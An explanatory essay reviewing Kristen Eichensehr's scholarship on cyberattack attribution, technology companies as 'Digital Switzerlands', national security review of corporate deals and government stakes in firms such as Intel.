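# Kristen Eichensehr on technology companies as foreign-policy actors and AI governance

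## Eichensehr's career and early work on cybersecurity

Kristen Eichensehr is a professor at Harvard Law School who writes about foreign relations, national security, cybersecurity and international law. Much of her work concerns private companies that do things people normally expect of governments, such as shutting down criminal networks or accusing a foreign army of theft, and how this affects legal accountability. None of her articles appears to take AI governance as its subject, so any implications for AI companies have to be inferred. Her later writing treats technology companies as would-be neutral powers ("Digital Switzerlands") and, in work with Cathy Hwang and Ashley Deeks, as instruments of national security policy. Both ideas build on three articles on cybersecurity that she published between 2015 and 2020.

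Eichensehr came to cybersecurity from legal practice. After Yale Law School she clerked for Merrick Garland, then an appeals court judge, and for Supreme Court Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Sonia Sotomayor. She was special assistant to the State Department's legal adviser in 2009–10 and advised clients on cybersecurity and international transactions at the law firm Covington & Burling in 2011–14 (Harvard Law School 2025). She taught at UCLA from 2014, moved to the University of Virginia in 2020, and joined Harvard on July 1, 2025 after a year as a visiting professor. In September 2026 Harvard launched a National Security Law & Policy Initiative with Eichensehr as faculty director. Its first year is about Congress and the separation of powers, and its second is about rebuilding an international legal order. In announcing the initiative, the school, rather than Eichensehr herself, listed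 artificial intelligence among the matters on which expanded presidential power now raises hard questions.

Eichensehr's main field is foreign relations law, the domestic law that determines who in a country may make and carry out its foreign policy. In the United States, the president, Congress, the courts and the fifty states usually compete for that authority. Technology companies don't fit this framework because they hold no public office, have no constitutional role in foreign affairs and can't be voted out. They are also hard to place in international law, since only the conduct of states directly creates customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. But a security firm that publicly identifies a Chinese army officer as a thief involves itself in relations between the United States and China.

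### Does the law apply at all?

In *Cyberwar & International Law Step Zero*, the earliest of the three articles, Eichensehr (2015) observed that lawyers repeatedly argue over whether the existing laws of war can govern a new weapon at all. They had this argument over nuclear weapons, drones and cyber weapons, and were having it over lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", the closest of her examples to AI. She called this the "step-zero" question, borrowing the name from American administrative law, where courts had a multi-step test for deferring to government agencies and "step zero" was the prior question of whether to use the test.

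She says the question recurs partly because states often develop new weapons and various groups have reasons to challenge their legality. The more interesting reason is consent, since states are generally bound only by rules they have accepted or at least not objected to. Somebody therefore has to show that a rule covers a new weapon, and if nobody can, no rule applies to it. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends recent legal scholarship, inferred that asking the question is a state's first step toward opting out.

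The usual answer is that existing law applies, with minor adjustments. Eichensehr gives several reasons. The laws of war are adaptable, and the interests behind them don't change with the technology. A rule that protects civilians from the consequences of fighting has the same purpose whether the danger is a shell or a piece of code. Lawyers also want some regulation in place from a weapon's first use. Borrowing the old rules gives them a working regime quickly, and at worst it carries over old disagreements. As she puts it, "imperfect law is preferable to no law at all." She accepts that new rules are sometimes needed, and proposes a few for cyberwar, but thinks they should make up a small fraction of the law on any given technology. The Jotwell reviewer says the answer is "inevitably" yes. Eichensehr says only "often" and "generally", and a few years later she found a question that existing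 law couldn't answer.

The Jotwell review extends the argument to civilian technology. When few people use a new product, lawyers ignore it. Once it spreads and some people are harmed, their lawyers look for an earlier case that seems similar enough. They always find one, so the old law applies, with tweaks. The reviewer, a self-described amateur in law and a long-time watcher of military technology, attributes this to a tension between inventors' desire for disruption and the stability that precedent is meant to provide. That seems right as a description, but the mechanism is different from the one for states. States' ability to withhold consent was central to the earlier explanation, and a company sued in a domestic court can't escape the law that way. The law also applies only after the harm, whereas the lawyers in Eichensehr's account wanted it in place at first use.

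### Companies doing the government's work

In her 2017 article *Public-Private Cybersecurity*, Eichensehr argued that the United States had already, without planning to, formed the kind of "public-private partnership" that people were calling for to fix its cybersecurity. Companies were performing functions that looked governmental, while the federal government sometimes acted more like a market participant than a regulator.

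Legal scholars had long worried about privatization's effect on public-law values, the standards people expect of governments, such as accountability, transparency, fairness and legality. When a government contracts out work, it chooses which tasks to hand over and can write those standards into the contract. In cybersecurity, companies choose for themselves which functions to take on, usually without a contract. Eichensehr concludes that this makes concerns about public-law values more serious and harder to remedy. She also adds security and privacy to the usual list of values, because cybersecurity affects both.

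One of her cases was botnets, which are networks of computers that someone has infected with malicious code and controls remotely. Microsoft has dismantled a number of them by filing civil lawsuits on its own initiative. According to CSIS's *Civil Takedowns*, a later analysis from a Washington think tank, the company asks a federal judge for an emergency order to disrupt the infrastructure, typically without the other side present and often before anyone has fully identified who runs it. The legal basis may be trademark or copyright law, which legislators wrote for commercial disputes. These suits put fairness at risk because the target gets no hearing before the order takes effect, and accountability at risk because a company picks which criminals to pursue. A judge must still approve the order, so there is more outside control than in her other cases.

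Eichensehr insists that threats to public values sometimes come from the government, and the trade in software vulnerabilities is an example. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Zero-days are traded globally, sometimes legally, and the people who find, sell and fix them are largely private. The government buys them too, and the National Security Agency devoted $25.1 million to covert purchases of vulnerabilities in the 2013 fiscal year. An agency that keeps a flaw secret in order to spy through it puts the security of everyone who runs the software at risk. Transparency also suffers, because the public can't judge the trade-off when the purchases are covert. The WannaCry ransomware illustrated the security risk in May 2017, three months after her article, when it reached more than 230,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. It reportedly used a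 hacking method that the NSA had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen and posted online.

Eichensehr has also written about attribution, which means identifying who carried out a cyberattack and, often, publicly accusing a state of it. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) recounts that the firm Mandiant identified an officer in the Chinese army's hacking unit in a February 2013 report, more than a year before American prosecutors indicted him. The report didn't need to be commissioned to have diplomatic weight. In her 2017 article, she had already raised due process and privacy concerns about naming individual hackers, who can't answer the charge and may be treated worse by their own government than by the accuser. She also argued, in the companies' favor, that a firm that publishes its attribution can be held to account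 for getting it wrong.

Eichensehr thought companies were, on the whole, supporting public values, but she called this alignment "a present fortuity, not a structural feature." If a firm's business interests changed, its conduct could change with them, and no contract or statute would prevent that. This is arguably the article's most durable claim, because it depends least on the details of cybersecurity.

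### When one state accuses another

Eichensehr devoted a 2020 article to attributing cyberattacks, a problem for which the "existing law will do" answer is not enough. The technical ability to identify attackers had improved a great deal. In 2010 a deputy defense secretary wrote that identifying an attacker might take months, if it was possible at all. By 2018 American intelligence officials were calling it "difficult but not impossible", mostly because hackers make mistakes, though the director of national intelligence had warned in 2017 that advances in AI might make it harder again. How much evidence an accuser has to show remained unsettled.

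The United States accuses foreign governments of cyberattacks through indictments, economic sanctions, technical alerts and public statements. A grand jury needs probable cause to indict, and the Treasury needs a reasonable basis for sanctions, but a public statement requires neither. Judges rarely test these accusations because the accused hackers stay away from American courts.

International law adds little. In 2015 a UN expert group that included China, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not specify how much evidence that takes or what kind. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that revealing evidence was a policy choice and not a legal duty. Britain took the same position in 2018, and France and the Netherlands followed in 2019. A customary rule forms when states generally do something out of a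 sense of legal obligation. Western governments often publish evidence, but by denying any obligation to do so, they keep the practice from becoming law.

Eichensehr thinks the four governments are right about current law, at least for attacks short of an armed attack, but shortsighted about what the law should be. Her proposal would let a state keep quiet about an attack, but a state that publicly names another would have to release enough evidence for others to crosscheck the accusation, either by repeating the analysis or by combining the evidence with their own information. She defines the standard by what outsiders can do with the evidence because formulas like "clear and convincing" confuse even American lawyers. She suggests the nearest equivalent is a "verifiable preponderance," meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not and that other people can check it. Graver charges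 would require more than this minimum. A government that can't meet the standard could still indict an individual hacker without naming the state behind the attack.

Governments often publish evidence when they accuse another state of a cyberattack, but Eichensehr argues that international law should require it. Customary law grows out of what states do, so false reports of what they do can corrupt it. She imagines a power failure in State A, which falsely blames State B and publishes no evidence for State B to rebut. State A can then claim that states do attack power grids, and cite the invented attack to justify a real one. In a real case from February 2020, Georgia, the United States, Britain and others accused Russian military intelligence of attacking Georgian websites. Britain put its confidence at 95 percent or more, but the accusers gave no evidence, and Russia denied the charge.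 The Czech foreign ministry backed the accusation while admitting that it lacked the primary forensic evidence and was relying on allies, which states outside an alliance are less likely to do.

It is unclear whether public accusations accomplish anything. After the 2014 indictment of Chinese officers, sources reported that China's military cut back its commercial spying. But in 2018 prosecutors charged hackers linked to a Chinese civilian ministry with thefts that had begun in 2014, and the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams declared the strategy a failure. Eichensehr concedes that accusations alone may not deter states. She considers agreed facts more important, since they let governments see what their rivals regard as escalation. Accusations also matter for retaliation. In *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* (2021), she pointed out that a wronged state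 may take countermeasures only against the state responsible.

### The Sony hack, checked against the rule

In December 2014 the FBI announced that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures. It said the attack resembled earlier North Korean attacks in its code, encryption algorithms and methods of deleting data, and used some of the same infrastructure. It said it was withholding other evidence to protect sensitive sources and methods. Britain's foreign secretary promptly condemned the attack, but many specialists were unconvinced. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the evidence tenuous, Goldsmith raised the possibility that another country was imitating North Korea, and a company called Norse claimed to have evidence against a Sony insider. In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, disclosed that the hackers had mistakenly revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used.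 The United States brought criminal charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018.

Eichensehr calls the initial evidence "very limited" and doesn't assess it further, but her test is easy enough to apply. The December announcement seems to fail it, because the FBI said the code was similar without publishing the code for comparison. Comey's addition was a better argument, but outsiders without their own records still had to take the FBI's word that the addresses belonged exclusively to North Korea. The 2018 charges came closer to meeting the test, but they came nearly four years after the hack. Anyone who supports the rule should be willing to accept that it would have required the FBI either to publish more in 2014 or to leave out North Korea's name, even though the government stood by its conclusion throughout and later brought charges based on it.

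The hack of the Democratic National Committee went differently because of private firms. CrowdStrike, which the committee had hired, accused Russia in June 2016 and published technical details. Other companies, including Fidelis and Mandiant, analyzed malware samples and confirmed the finding within weeks. The US government did not accuse Russia until October. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2019) argued that private attributions are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and that they cover attacks governments prefer not to discuss. She wants firms to follow the same standard as governments, though international law wouldn't bind them to it. She also expects their detailed reports to make the public demand more of governments, much as television crime dramas are said to make jurors demand more of prosecutors.

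This is why she resists handing attribution to a single international body, as several companies and think tanks have proposed. She would welcome one as an additional source of attributions, but as the only source it would be slow, short of resources, and hard for China and its allies to believe. Her preferred system also has weaknesses, some of which she names: firms make accusations partly for marketing, some have ties to governments, and most of those confirming one another's findings are Western. The Russian company Kaspersky has described hacking tools widely understood to be American without ever naming the United States. In an opinion piece for Defense One, Eichensehr warned that if Washington left accusations to companies, it risked losing control of the narrative and of emerging legal norms.

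### Sources and methods

The resisting governments haven't explained their position in detail, so Eichensehr reconstructs it. One likely fear is that a legal rule would require more evidence than they now choose to give. She argues that they should set the standard themselves before other states or the private firms set a higher one.

The better objection is that publishing evidence exposes intelligence sources. A government may know who ordered an attack because it has an informant or has broken into the attacker's network, and it could lose that source by publishing the proof. Eichensehr suspects that China and Russia favor an evidence requirement partly because it would force their accusers to reveal how they got their information or to accuse less often. She accepts that the concern is legitimate and will keep some accusations private. But detailed American indictments show that governments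 can often build a public case without revealing secrets, or by revealing so little that the case is still worth making. Where they can't, they may be able to rely on evidence that private firms have already published. A clear standard would also assure a government that others will believe it if it does disclose secrets.

The reply is strong for cases like the Democratic National Committee hack, where a private firm had access to the victim's network, but weaker where the decisive proof is a secret intercept. Eichensehr partly concedes this elsewhere in the article, when she argues against relying on an international body. One of her reasons is that some attributions may need the intelligence resources of powerful states, which the body wouldn't have. Private firms wouldn't have them either. In those cases, a government with a true accusation must reveal its source or not name the state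 responsible. Eichensehr would accept that loss, since she calls deterring unsubstantiated accusations "a feature, not a bug" and prefers fewer but credible accusations to a larger number of doubtful ones.

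## The case for technology companies as neutral powers, and the case against

Technology companies sometimes have to defend their customers against a government. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference that the industry needed to become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and help no government attack them. In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr (2019) found two claims in this phrase. Parity means that companies are the equals of governments, and neutrality means that they don't take sides between governments. She used the plural in her title because the companies resemble several independent neutral countries more than the cantons of one.

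### From complicity to resistance

A decade earlier, the same companies had a reputation for obliging governments. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities the email records of two dissidents, who went to prison. At a hearing in February 2006, an American congressman accused Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco of "sickening collaboration" with China. Partly because of the bad publicity, the companies began to push back. In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, apparently to read the email of human rights activists. Two months later, it stopped censoring its Chinese search site. In 2012, it began warning users when it believed a foreign state was trying to hack them, and Facebook, Yahoo and Microsoft followed in 2015.

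Technology companies began resisting the US government after June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. Early reports said the National Security Agency was tapping directly into the servers of nine internet companies. The companies denied allowing it, and cooperating with Washington became bad for business. Google asked the secret surveillance court for permission to publish how many orders it received, other companies joined in, and the government compromised in January 2014. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone belonging to one of the San Bernardino shooters. The government dropped its demand the day before the hearing, after paying someone else for a way to unlock the phone.

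The Yale Law Journal article *The Un-Territoriality of Data* recounts Microsoft's best-known case. In December 2013, federal agents served the company with a warrant for an email account whose messages it stored in Dublin, Ireland. Microsoft handed over the account information it held in the United States but refused to produce the messages, arguing that an American warrant didn't apply abroad. An appeals court agreed in 2016.

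In *Data Extraterritoriality* (2017), Eichensehr explained why the question was so hard. International rules on jurisdiction assume that people and things have a knowable location, but data may be anywhere, parts of one file may be in several places, and people can read it without being near it. She was responding to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of experts tried to restate existing international law on cyber operations. She objected that nobody can restate unsettled law, and used the Microsoft case as her example.

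Congress then settled the question in American law with the CLOUD Act of March 23, 2018, which amended a 1986 statute so that warrants cover data an American provider controls even if it is stored abroad. The act also provided for agreements with other governments on cross-border demands for data, as De Hert and Thumfart note. The Supreme Court, which had agreed to hear the Microsoft case, dismissed it as moot less than two years after Microsoft's victory.

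### Parity

The case for parity starts with the companies' size. In 2018 Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users, more than the population of China, and even Apple, with an estimated 588 million users, would have ranked third among countries by population. Switzerland, by comparison, has just over eight million people. In a ranking of governments and corporations by 2015 revenue, Apple came 25th, just behind India and several places ahead of Switzerland.

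The companies also do things that governments do. In 2014 a group including Cisco, Microsoft and FireEye removed more than 43,000 installations of spying tools that they attributed to Chinese intelligence. They planned and ran the operation without law enforcement. Denmark has to some extent treated the companies as peers. In 2017 it sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley, and its foreign minister called them "a type of new nations."

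Eichensehr doesn't claim that technology companies are states. They have no territory and no right to use force. She considers four kinds of sovereignty that the political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished: recognition by other states, freedom from outside authority, effective control at home, and control over what crosses the border. The companies have none of these, though they come closest to the last because they influence flows of information.

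The numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. As she acknowledges, Facebook's power over a user is much more limited than a government's power over a citizen. Wealth is not unique to technology companies either, since Walmart and Royal Dutch Shell both ranked above Apple. In her view, technology companies differ because they want to be global rather than national, have continuing relationships with users who trust them with sensitive information, and depend on being attractive to the public, whereas older multinationals often came to extract resources. These features would make it easier for a company to stay independent of its home government, so they support the claim to neutrality more than the claim to parity. In 2019, she thought the idea probably applied only to American and Western European companies, which she saw as risking regulation by their governments "but not nationalization".

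### Neutrality

For the companies, neutrality means doing for the United States only what they would do for any government. They have an obvious commercial reason to take this position. Apple made only 36.8 percent of its sales in the United States in fiscal 2017, and about nine in ten of Facebook's monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada. In the San Bernardino case, Apple argued that if it built a tool for the FBI, foreign governments would soon demand the same one. By early 2019, more than sixty companies had signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises." The pledge made no exception for the U.S. government, but it left open who would decide which citizens were innocent.

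Eichensehr compares these promises with the international law of neutrality. In a war, the parties may not attack a neutral country or move troops and munitions across it. In return, the neutral country must not let them use its territory for the war, and if it restricts their access to its communications, it must restrict both sides equally. Smith similarly asked governments to leave private companies and civilian infrastructure alone, and promised that the industry would play defense for everybody. The comparison is only an analogy, because the law of neutrality binds states and applies only during wars between them, while the companies want their neutrality to hold in peacetime.

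Eichensehr doubts that the companies will ever be perfectly neutral. They are headquartered in the United States, and courts can compel them wherever they have staff or assets. If a government insists, a company must obey or leave the market, a choice that Switzerland doesn't face. The companies' weak claim to parity with states therefore also weakens their claim to neutrality.

Neutrality can also become an excuse for doing nothing. In the Second World War, Switzerland bought gold from Germany, which gave the Germans foreign currency to spend on their war economy. A commission of historians later found that neutrality had neither required nor prohibited the purchases. Eichensehr sees the same problem in social media companies' failure to stop Russian agents from using their platforms before the 2016 American election.

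### When a company will fight

Eichensehr proposes a model of when companies resist governments. She pictures governments, companies and users as a triangle in which any two can ally against the third. A company will fight a government when it believes, and can credibly argue, that it is protecting users from that government, and has a plausible legal case. It will comply, or "fold", when it thinks users and the government are on the same side.

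This explains why a company that goes to court over encryption will routinely remove posts that break local law. Germany and the United States have different rules on hate speech because their voters and legislatures made different choices, and an American company has little standing to overrule either. But some cases are harder to place:

- **Undemocratic governments.** In 2017 Apple removed apps that let Chinese users evade censorship. It argued that users were better off if it stayed in China. Eichensehr calls this kind of defense "highly debatable" and allows that it could be either a rationalization or a reasonable judgment.
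- **Laws with effects abroad.** France ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide under Europe's "right to be forgotten." This set Europeans who wanted privacy against users elsewhere who wanted information. Google chose to fight.
- **Attacks nobody notices.** A company can't resist what it hasn't seen, and Facebook admitted that it was too slow to spot the Russian campaign in 2016.

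The model's main weakness is that the company decides for itself what its users want. Almost any surrender to a government can be explained afterward by saying the company thought its users agreed with that government. Predicting anything with the model requires evidence of users' interests that doesn't come from the company, and that evidence is hard to get for a country like China. The model works best where users and the government are plainly in conflict, as when a government wants to weaken the security of everyone's phone.

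### Is this a good role for companies?

Eichensehr proposes four tests: individual freedom, democracy, public-law values and durability. On freedom, she acknowledges that the companies add another layer of power over people, because how they write their software determines what users can do. But sometimes only the companies can challenge a government. They receive the demands for data, which users may never hear about, and courts have turned away people who couldn't prove that the government was watching them. The companies can also pay for excellent lawyers. She borrows James Madison's argument that state and federal governments would protect the people by checking each other, and concludes that the companies often do strengthen users against governments. This conclusion is limited because it leaves aside what the companies themselves do with the data.

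Unlike Madison's two governments, the companies don't answer to voters. Facebook began letting users vote on some policies in 2009, but few voted, and it ended the practice. Users can leave a company more easily than they can change citizenship, but leaving every large technology company is harder when nearly all new smartphones run Apple's or Google's software. The companies do have one advantage over a national government in protecting foreigners. The United States holds that foreigners abroad have no legal right to protection from its surveillance, but a company with mostly foreign users could hardly take that position and expect to keep its users.

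Eichensehr's earlier work tied public-law values to public functions, but going to court to resist a search warrant isn't clearly a public function. To test companies against those values, she therefore suggests basing their duty to uphold them on the companies' status instead. A company with both great power over individuals and power comparable to a government's would take on some of a government's responsibilities.

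Those responsibilities are hard to enforce. Legislators can protect users from companies, and the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain have proposed making online services "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users. But a government has little reason to make companies better at resisting it. If it could define how companies must protect users, it might order them to weaken their encryption. Eichensehr therefore relies on softer pressures, such as competition, industry standards and narrow laws aimed at foreign governments. Google published the first report on government demands in 2010, and competitors came under pressure to do the same, though Amazon held out until 2015.

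These pressures work only while users care, so she worries that they may not last. After a terrorist attack, users might side with the government, or they might get used to surveillance. Governments can also make it harder for companies to resist. In 2016, for example, Brazilian police arrested a Facebook executive in a dispute over WhatsApp messages and released him a day later. She lists some things that might hold the companies to their role, including ratings by civil liberties groups and European laws requiring them to report government demands, but calls them "fragile and incomplete."

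Eichensehr ends with the sale of artificial intelligence and other advanced technology to armed forces, which she thought might make neutrality impossible. Google had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested, while Microsoft was willing to sell to the Pentagon. Selling to no military might be bad business, selling to all of them would be dangerous, and selling to only some would mean choosing sides.

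### The objection that states still rule

Andrew Keane Woods, then a law professor at the University of Arizona, argued in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns* (2018) that the real struggle over the internet is between states, and that the important question is which of them get their way and how. He thinks comparing technology companies with states draws attention away from that struggle.

Woods points partly to the companies' inconsistency as evidence. Some firms sell police the tools to open the phones that Apple won't unlock. Many companies that now resist surveillance cooperated much more before Snowden's disclosures. Apple fought the FBI over one phone and the next year built a data center in China to comply with Chinese cybersecurity law. In his view, these companies exploit differences between countries' laws and avoid costly rules for as long as they can, as international businesses always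 have.

He asks readers to imagine a country where a few chains like Costco replace thousands of family shops. Tax collectors now face better lawyers and more lobbying, but they also get better records and have fewer firms to audit. Nobody would say the country had lost its sovereignty. He thinks the same is true of Google, because companies can lobby for rules but only the state can make them. When Apple defeats the FBI, the FBI can still go to a judge or to Congress. If Congress refuses, the police don't get what they wanted, but the state has still decided the matter.

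Woods also thinks resistance can backfire. Police in India who need data from an American company have no influence in Washington, so their quickest option is to pressure the company's local staff. If companies delay until someone raids their offices, governments will conclude that they need to keep data within their borders, where they can control it. Users could then have less privacy than if the companies had accommodated reasonable demands earlier.

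Woods is right that technology companies aren't sovereign. When Microsoft won in court, for example, Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act. But Eichensehr had already conceded that the companies are subject to the law wherever they operate, and her triangle doesn't require them to be sovereign. Woods's test also counts the state as having prevailed whether a surveillance bill passes or fails, so it can't show whether company resistance made any difference. For someone whose messages the police want, it matters a great deal whether the police need a new law to read them. A company may also make surveillance harder in the United States while making it easier in China, which is more damaging to Eichensehr's case. The difference arises because China is willing to exclude companies that refuse its terms, which supports Woods's view that states with enough determination get what they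 want.

A reviewer for Jotwell was harsher about the metaphor, calling Microsoft's appeal to neutrality "primitive and laughable" on its face. Technology has politics, and a company doesn't become neutral by comparing itself to Switzerland. The reviewer noted that Google's Eric Schmidt had made the same comparison years earlier, in a failed attempt to reassure a media executive that Google had no agenda toward the entertainment industry. The reviewer still admired Eichensehr's article because it uses the metaphor as a diagnostic tool without accepting it, and thinks it would be a mistake to read the article as a defense of the large companies on the ground that breaking them up would remove a check on governments. The text supports the reviewer, since Eichensehr calls the companies' claim "undoubtedly self-interested", describes them as "fundamentally undemocratic", and warns that the strength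 they gain against governments could also help them escape regulation of how they treat users.

### Neutrality in the Ukraine war

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these promises. When Microsoft found destructive software aimed at the Ukrainian government, it updated its own systems within hours to block it. It also shared the code with European governments at the White House's request. In *Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and the Lessons for International Law*, Eichensehr (2022) counted this among the possible reasons Russian cyberattacks had done less damage than people expected. Her essay is about cyber defense and the need for clearer rules, and she doesn't discuss whether Microsoft was still neutral.

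On the evidence Eichensehr gives, Microsoft kept Smith's promise to defend customers and attack nobody. It defended a customer under attack, as the triangle predicts. But it shared the code with one group of governments because Washington asked, which is hard to reconcile with his promise to treat all governments alike. When one country invades another, a company may not be able to both protect its users and stay impartial. The triangle is also less useful here because the user that needed protection was itself a government at war.

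SpaceX went further. Its Starlink satellites restored Ukrainian military communications after a Russian cyberattack had disabled most of them, and Eichensehr notes that a Ukrainian unit used the satellites to connect drones attacking Russian forces. Abels (2024), in *Private infrastructure in geopolitical conflicts*, reports that more than 20,000 terminals reached Ukraine, but that SpaceX changed course from the summer of 2022. It asked the US government to pay its costs, and Ukrainian troops began to lose their connections along the front. In February 2023 the company announced that Ukraine could no longer use the service for offensive operations.

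That resembles Smith's rule of defense only, but Abels says SpaceX acted because it wanted money and contracts, mostly from the United States, and wanted to appease other states it depended on, above all China. A neutral country that restricts communications must restrict both sides, but this limit applied only to the army SpaceX had been supplying. SpaceX is an awkward test of Eichensehr's theory, though, because it is partly a defense company and she had contrasted the Digital Switzerlands with defense contractors.

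Tobias Liebetrau and Jeppe Jacobsen found that private infrastructure had become part of how Ukraine functions as a state at war, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* (2025). Amazon and Microsoft helped move government data to data centers in NATO countries, where the alliance's deterrence indirectly protected it. Intelligence services and EU institutions cite Microsoft's reports on Russian cyberattacks, which gives the company influence over what governments regard as a threat. The university also says that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, turned off Starlink coverage over Crimea because he feared nuclear escalation. Accounts differ on whether he cut the service or declined to switch it on, but in both cases he made a military decision that no government controlled.

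Liebetrau thinks people should ask how states and technology companies share power and responsibility, rather than whether states are losing power to the companies. That is a fair criticism of both Eichensehr's parity question and Woods's reply. Still, Abels found that governments acted to manage their dependence on SpaceX. China and the European Union chose to build their own satellite networks, while the United States used its economic influence to keep the company cooperative.

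## The case that companies are becoming instruments of national security policy

In 2019 Eichensehr thought Western technology companies risked regulation by their own governments but not nationalization. In August 2025 the US government announced it was taking a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. In between, she wrote about how the government was treating more and more ordinary business as a security matter, starting with a committee that few companies used to worry about.

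### How a business deal becomes a security matter

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members come from departments such as Defense, State and Justice. In *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023), Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang, a specialist in corporate contracts, call the spread of such reviews into more and more deals "national security creep."

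The buyer and seller usually begin by consulting the committee informally. A full written notice then starts a 45-day review, in which officials consider whether the buyer might want to do harm, how exposed the American business is, and how serious the damage could be. If a risk remains, or if a foreign government controls the buyer, they open a 45-day investigation, which they can extend by 15 days. The committee may negotiate a mitigation agreement that, for example, limits who can see customer data or puts a government-approved security officer inside the company. About 12 percent of the notices filed in 2020 led to such an agreement. If mitigation isn't enough, the committee can recommend that the president block the deal, and the president has 15 days to decide. The formal process can last up to 120 days. Presidents had blocked only seven deals by the time of the essay, partly because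 companies tend to withdraw first.

President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975, and in 1988 Congress gave the president power to block deals. Congress expanded the committee's powers most in 2018, mostly because of concern about Chinese investment. It extended reviews to some purchases of land and to minority investments in businesses that hold critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also let the committee make some filings mandatory, and a company that fails to file can now be fined as much as the value of the deal. In 2019 CFIUS made a Chinese company give up its 60 percent stake in the dating app Grindr. The committee did not publicly explain why, but reports suggested that it feared China could get American officials' personal data.

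Other countries have adopted similar systems, with American encouragement. Britain intervened in deals on security grounds only twelve times between 2002 and 2020, but expected at least 1,000 notifications a year under its new law. The United States also began restricting American investment abroad. In 2021 President Biden barred Americans from investing in 59 companies linked to China's military or surveillance industries.

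Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, went through the process in 2012. It bought several companies that were developing wind farms near a US Navy base in Oregon and told CFIUS only afterward, saying that the purchase posed no threat. The committee disagreed and imposed restrictions, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The law bars courts from reviewing such an order, but Ralls sued anyway. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that it could still decide whether Ralls had received a fair hearing. It ruled that Ralls had not, because the company had no chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The judges weren't sure that this would have changed the president's decision, and Ralls eventually settled and sold the companies.

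The main problem for people negotiating a deal is uncertainty. Lawyers usually assume that careful work on a contract reduces the risk of an expensive dispute later. That assumption fits antitrust review, because regulators publish the deal size that requires a filing, past cases are public, and regulators rarely reopen a deal after it closes. CFIUS, by contrast, works in secret and can review an unfiled deal many years after it closes. In 2021 it reviewed a Chinese firm's purchase of Magnachip, a chipmaker based in South Korea, apparently because Magnachip was a Delaware corporation with a few other American ties. Eichensehr and Hwang conclude that money spent on preparation may be wasted.

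That seems too strong for companies that can anticipate a review. As they note in a footnote, CFIUS generally doesn't reopen a deal it has cleared, so filing early still gives companies a good deal of certainty. The problem is worse for companies like Magnachip, which had little reason to think the rules covered them. It is hard to tell how common such cases are. The committee looked at 117 unfiled deals in 2020 and 135 in 2021, but the number for which it requested a filing fell from 17 to 8.

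### Will judges keep deferring?

American judges usually defer to the executive on national security because it has more expertise and better information. Eichensehr and Hwang describe three ways judges might respond as the government applies the national security label to more and more business. They might extend the same deference to the new claims. They might grow skeptical of all security claims, including those about war and terrorism. Or they might keep deferring on traditional threats but examine economic ones more closely.

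Early rulings suggested that courts were somewhat skeptical of the government's national security claims. In 2021 a federal court blocked the Defense Department from putting Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, on a list of companies linked to China's military. It did the same for Luokung, a mapping company, after finding that the department had relied on "a handful of innocuous facts" from press releases. The judge wrote that deference is "only appropriate when national security interests are actually at stake." But these were preliminary rulings by trial judges, and the department's cases were weak. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave substantial weight to the government's fears about data. That case involved an act of Congress, so it doesn't settle how judges will treat the president acting alone.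 *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli 2026) raises the same problem about the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Eichensehr and Hwang decline to say whether the growth of security reviews is good or bad overall. Eichensehr is much less reserved in her next account of government intervention in business.

### The new command economy

The sale of U.S. Steel connects the two accounts. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying the company. President Trump approved the purchase later that year, on condition that the government receive a "golden share", the first it had ever held. According to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, this share lets the government veto plant closures, among other things. Mitigation agreements are usually meant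 to keep a foreign buyer away from something sensitive, but this veto gives the government a lasting say in how an American manufacturer is run.

In *National Security and the New Command Economy* (2026), Eichensehr and Ashley Deeks, a national security scholar at the University of Virginia, see such arrangements as a sharp break with an economic system in which the market determines which businesses succeed or fail. They also see continuity, since administrations of both parties have said for years that "economic security is national security" and have relied on sanctions, export controls, tariffs and investment reviews. They identify five roles that companies now play in security policy.

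The government gets directly involved in some companies because they are essential to supply chains. In the best-known case, it took a stake in Intel. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *When Washington Buys Intel, It Owns You Too*, a critical account from a free-market think tank, puts the stake at 433 million shares. In exchange, Intel received $3.2 billion from a Pentagon chip program and $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The total comes to about $20.50 a share. Frazier and Harrell, discussing the deal on a Lawfare podcast, noted Trump's promise that "there will be more transactions". The Cato Institute's *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* later counted direct government stakes in twelve private firms.

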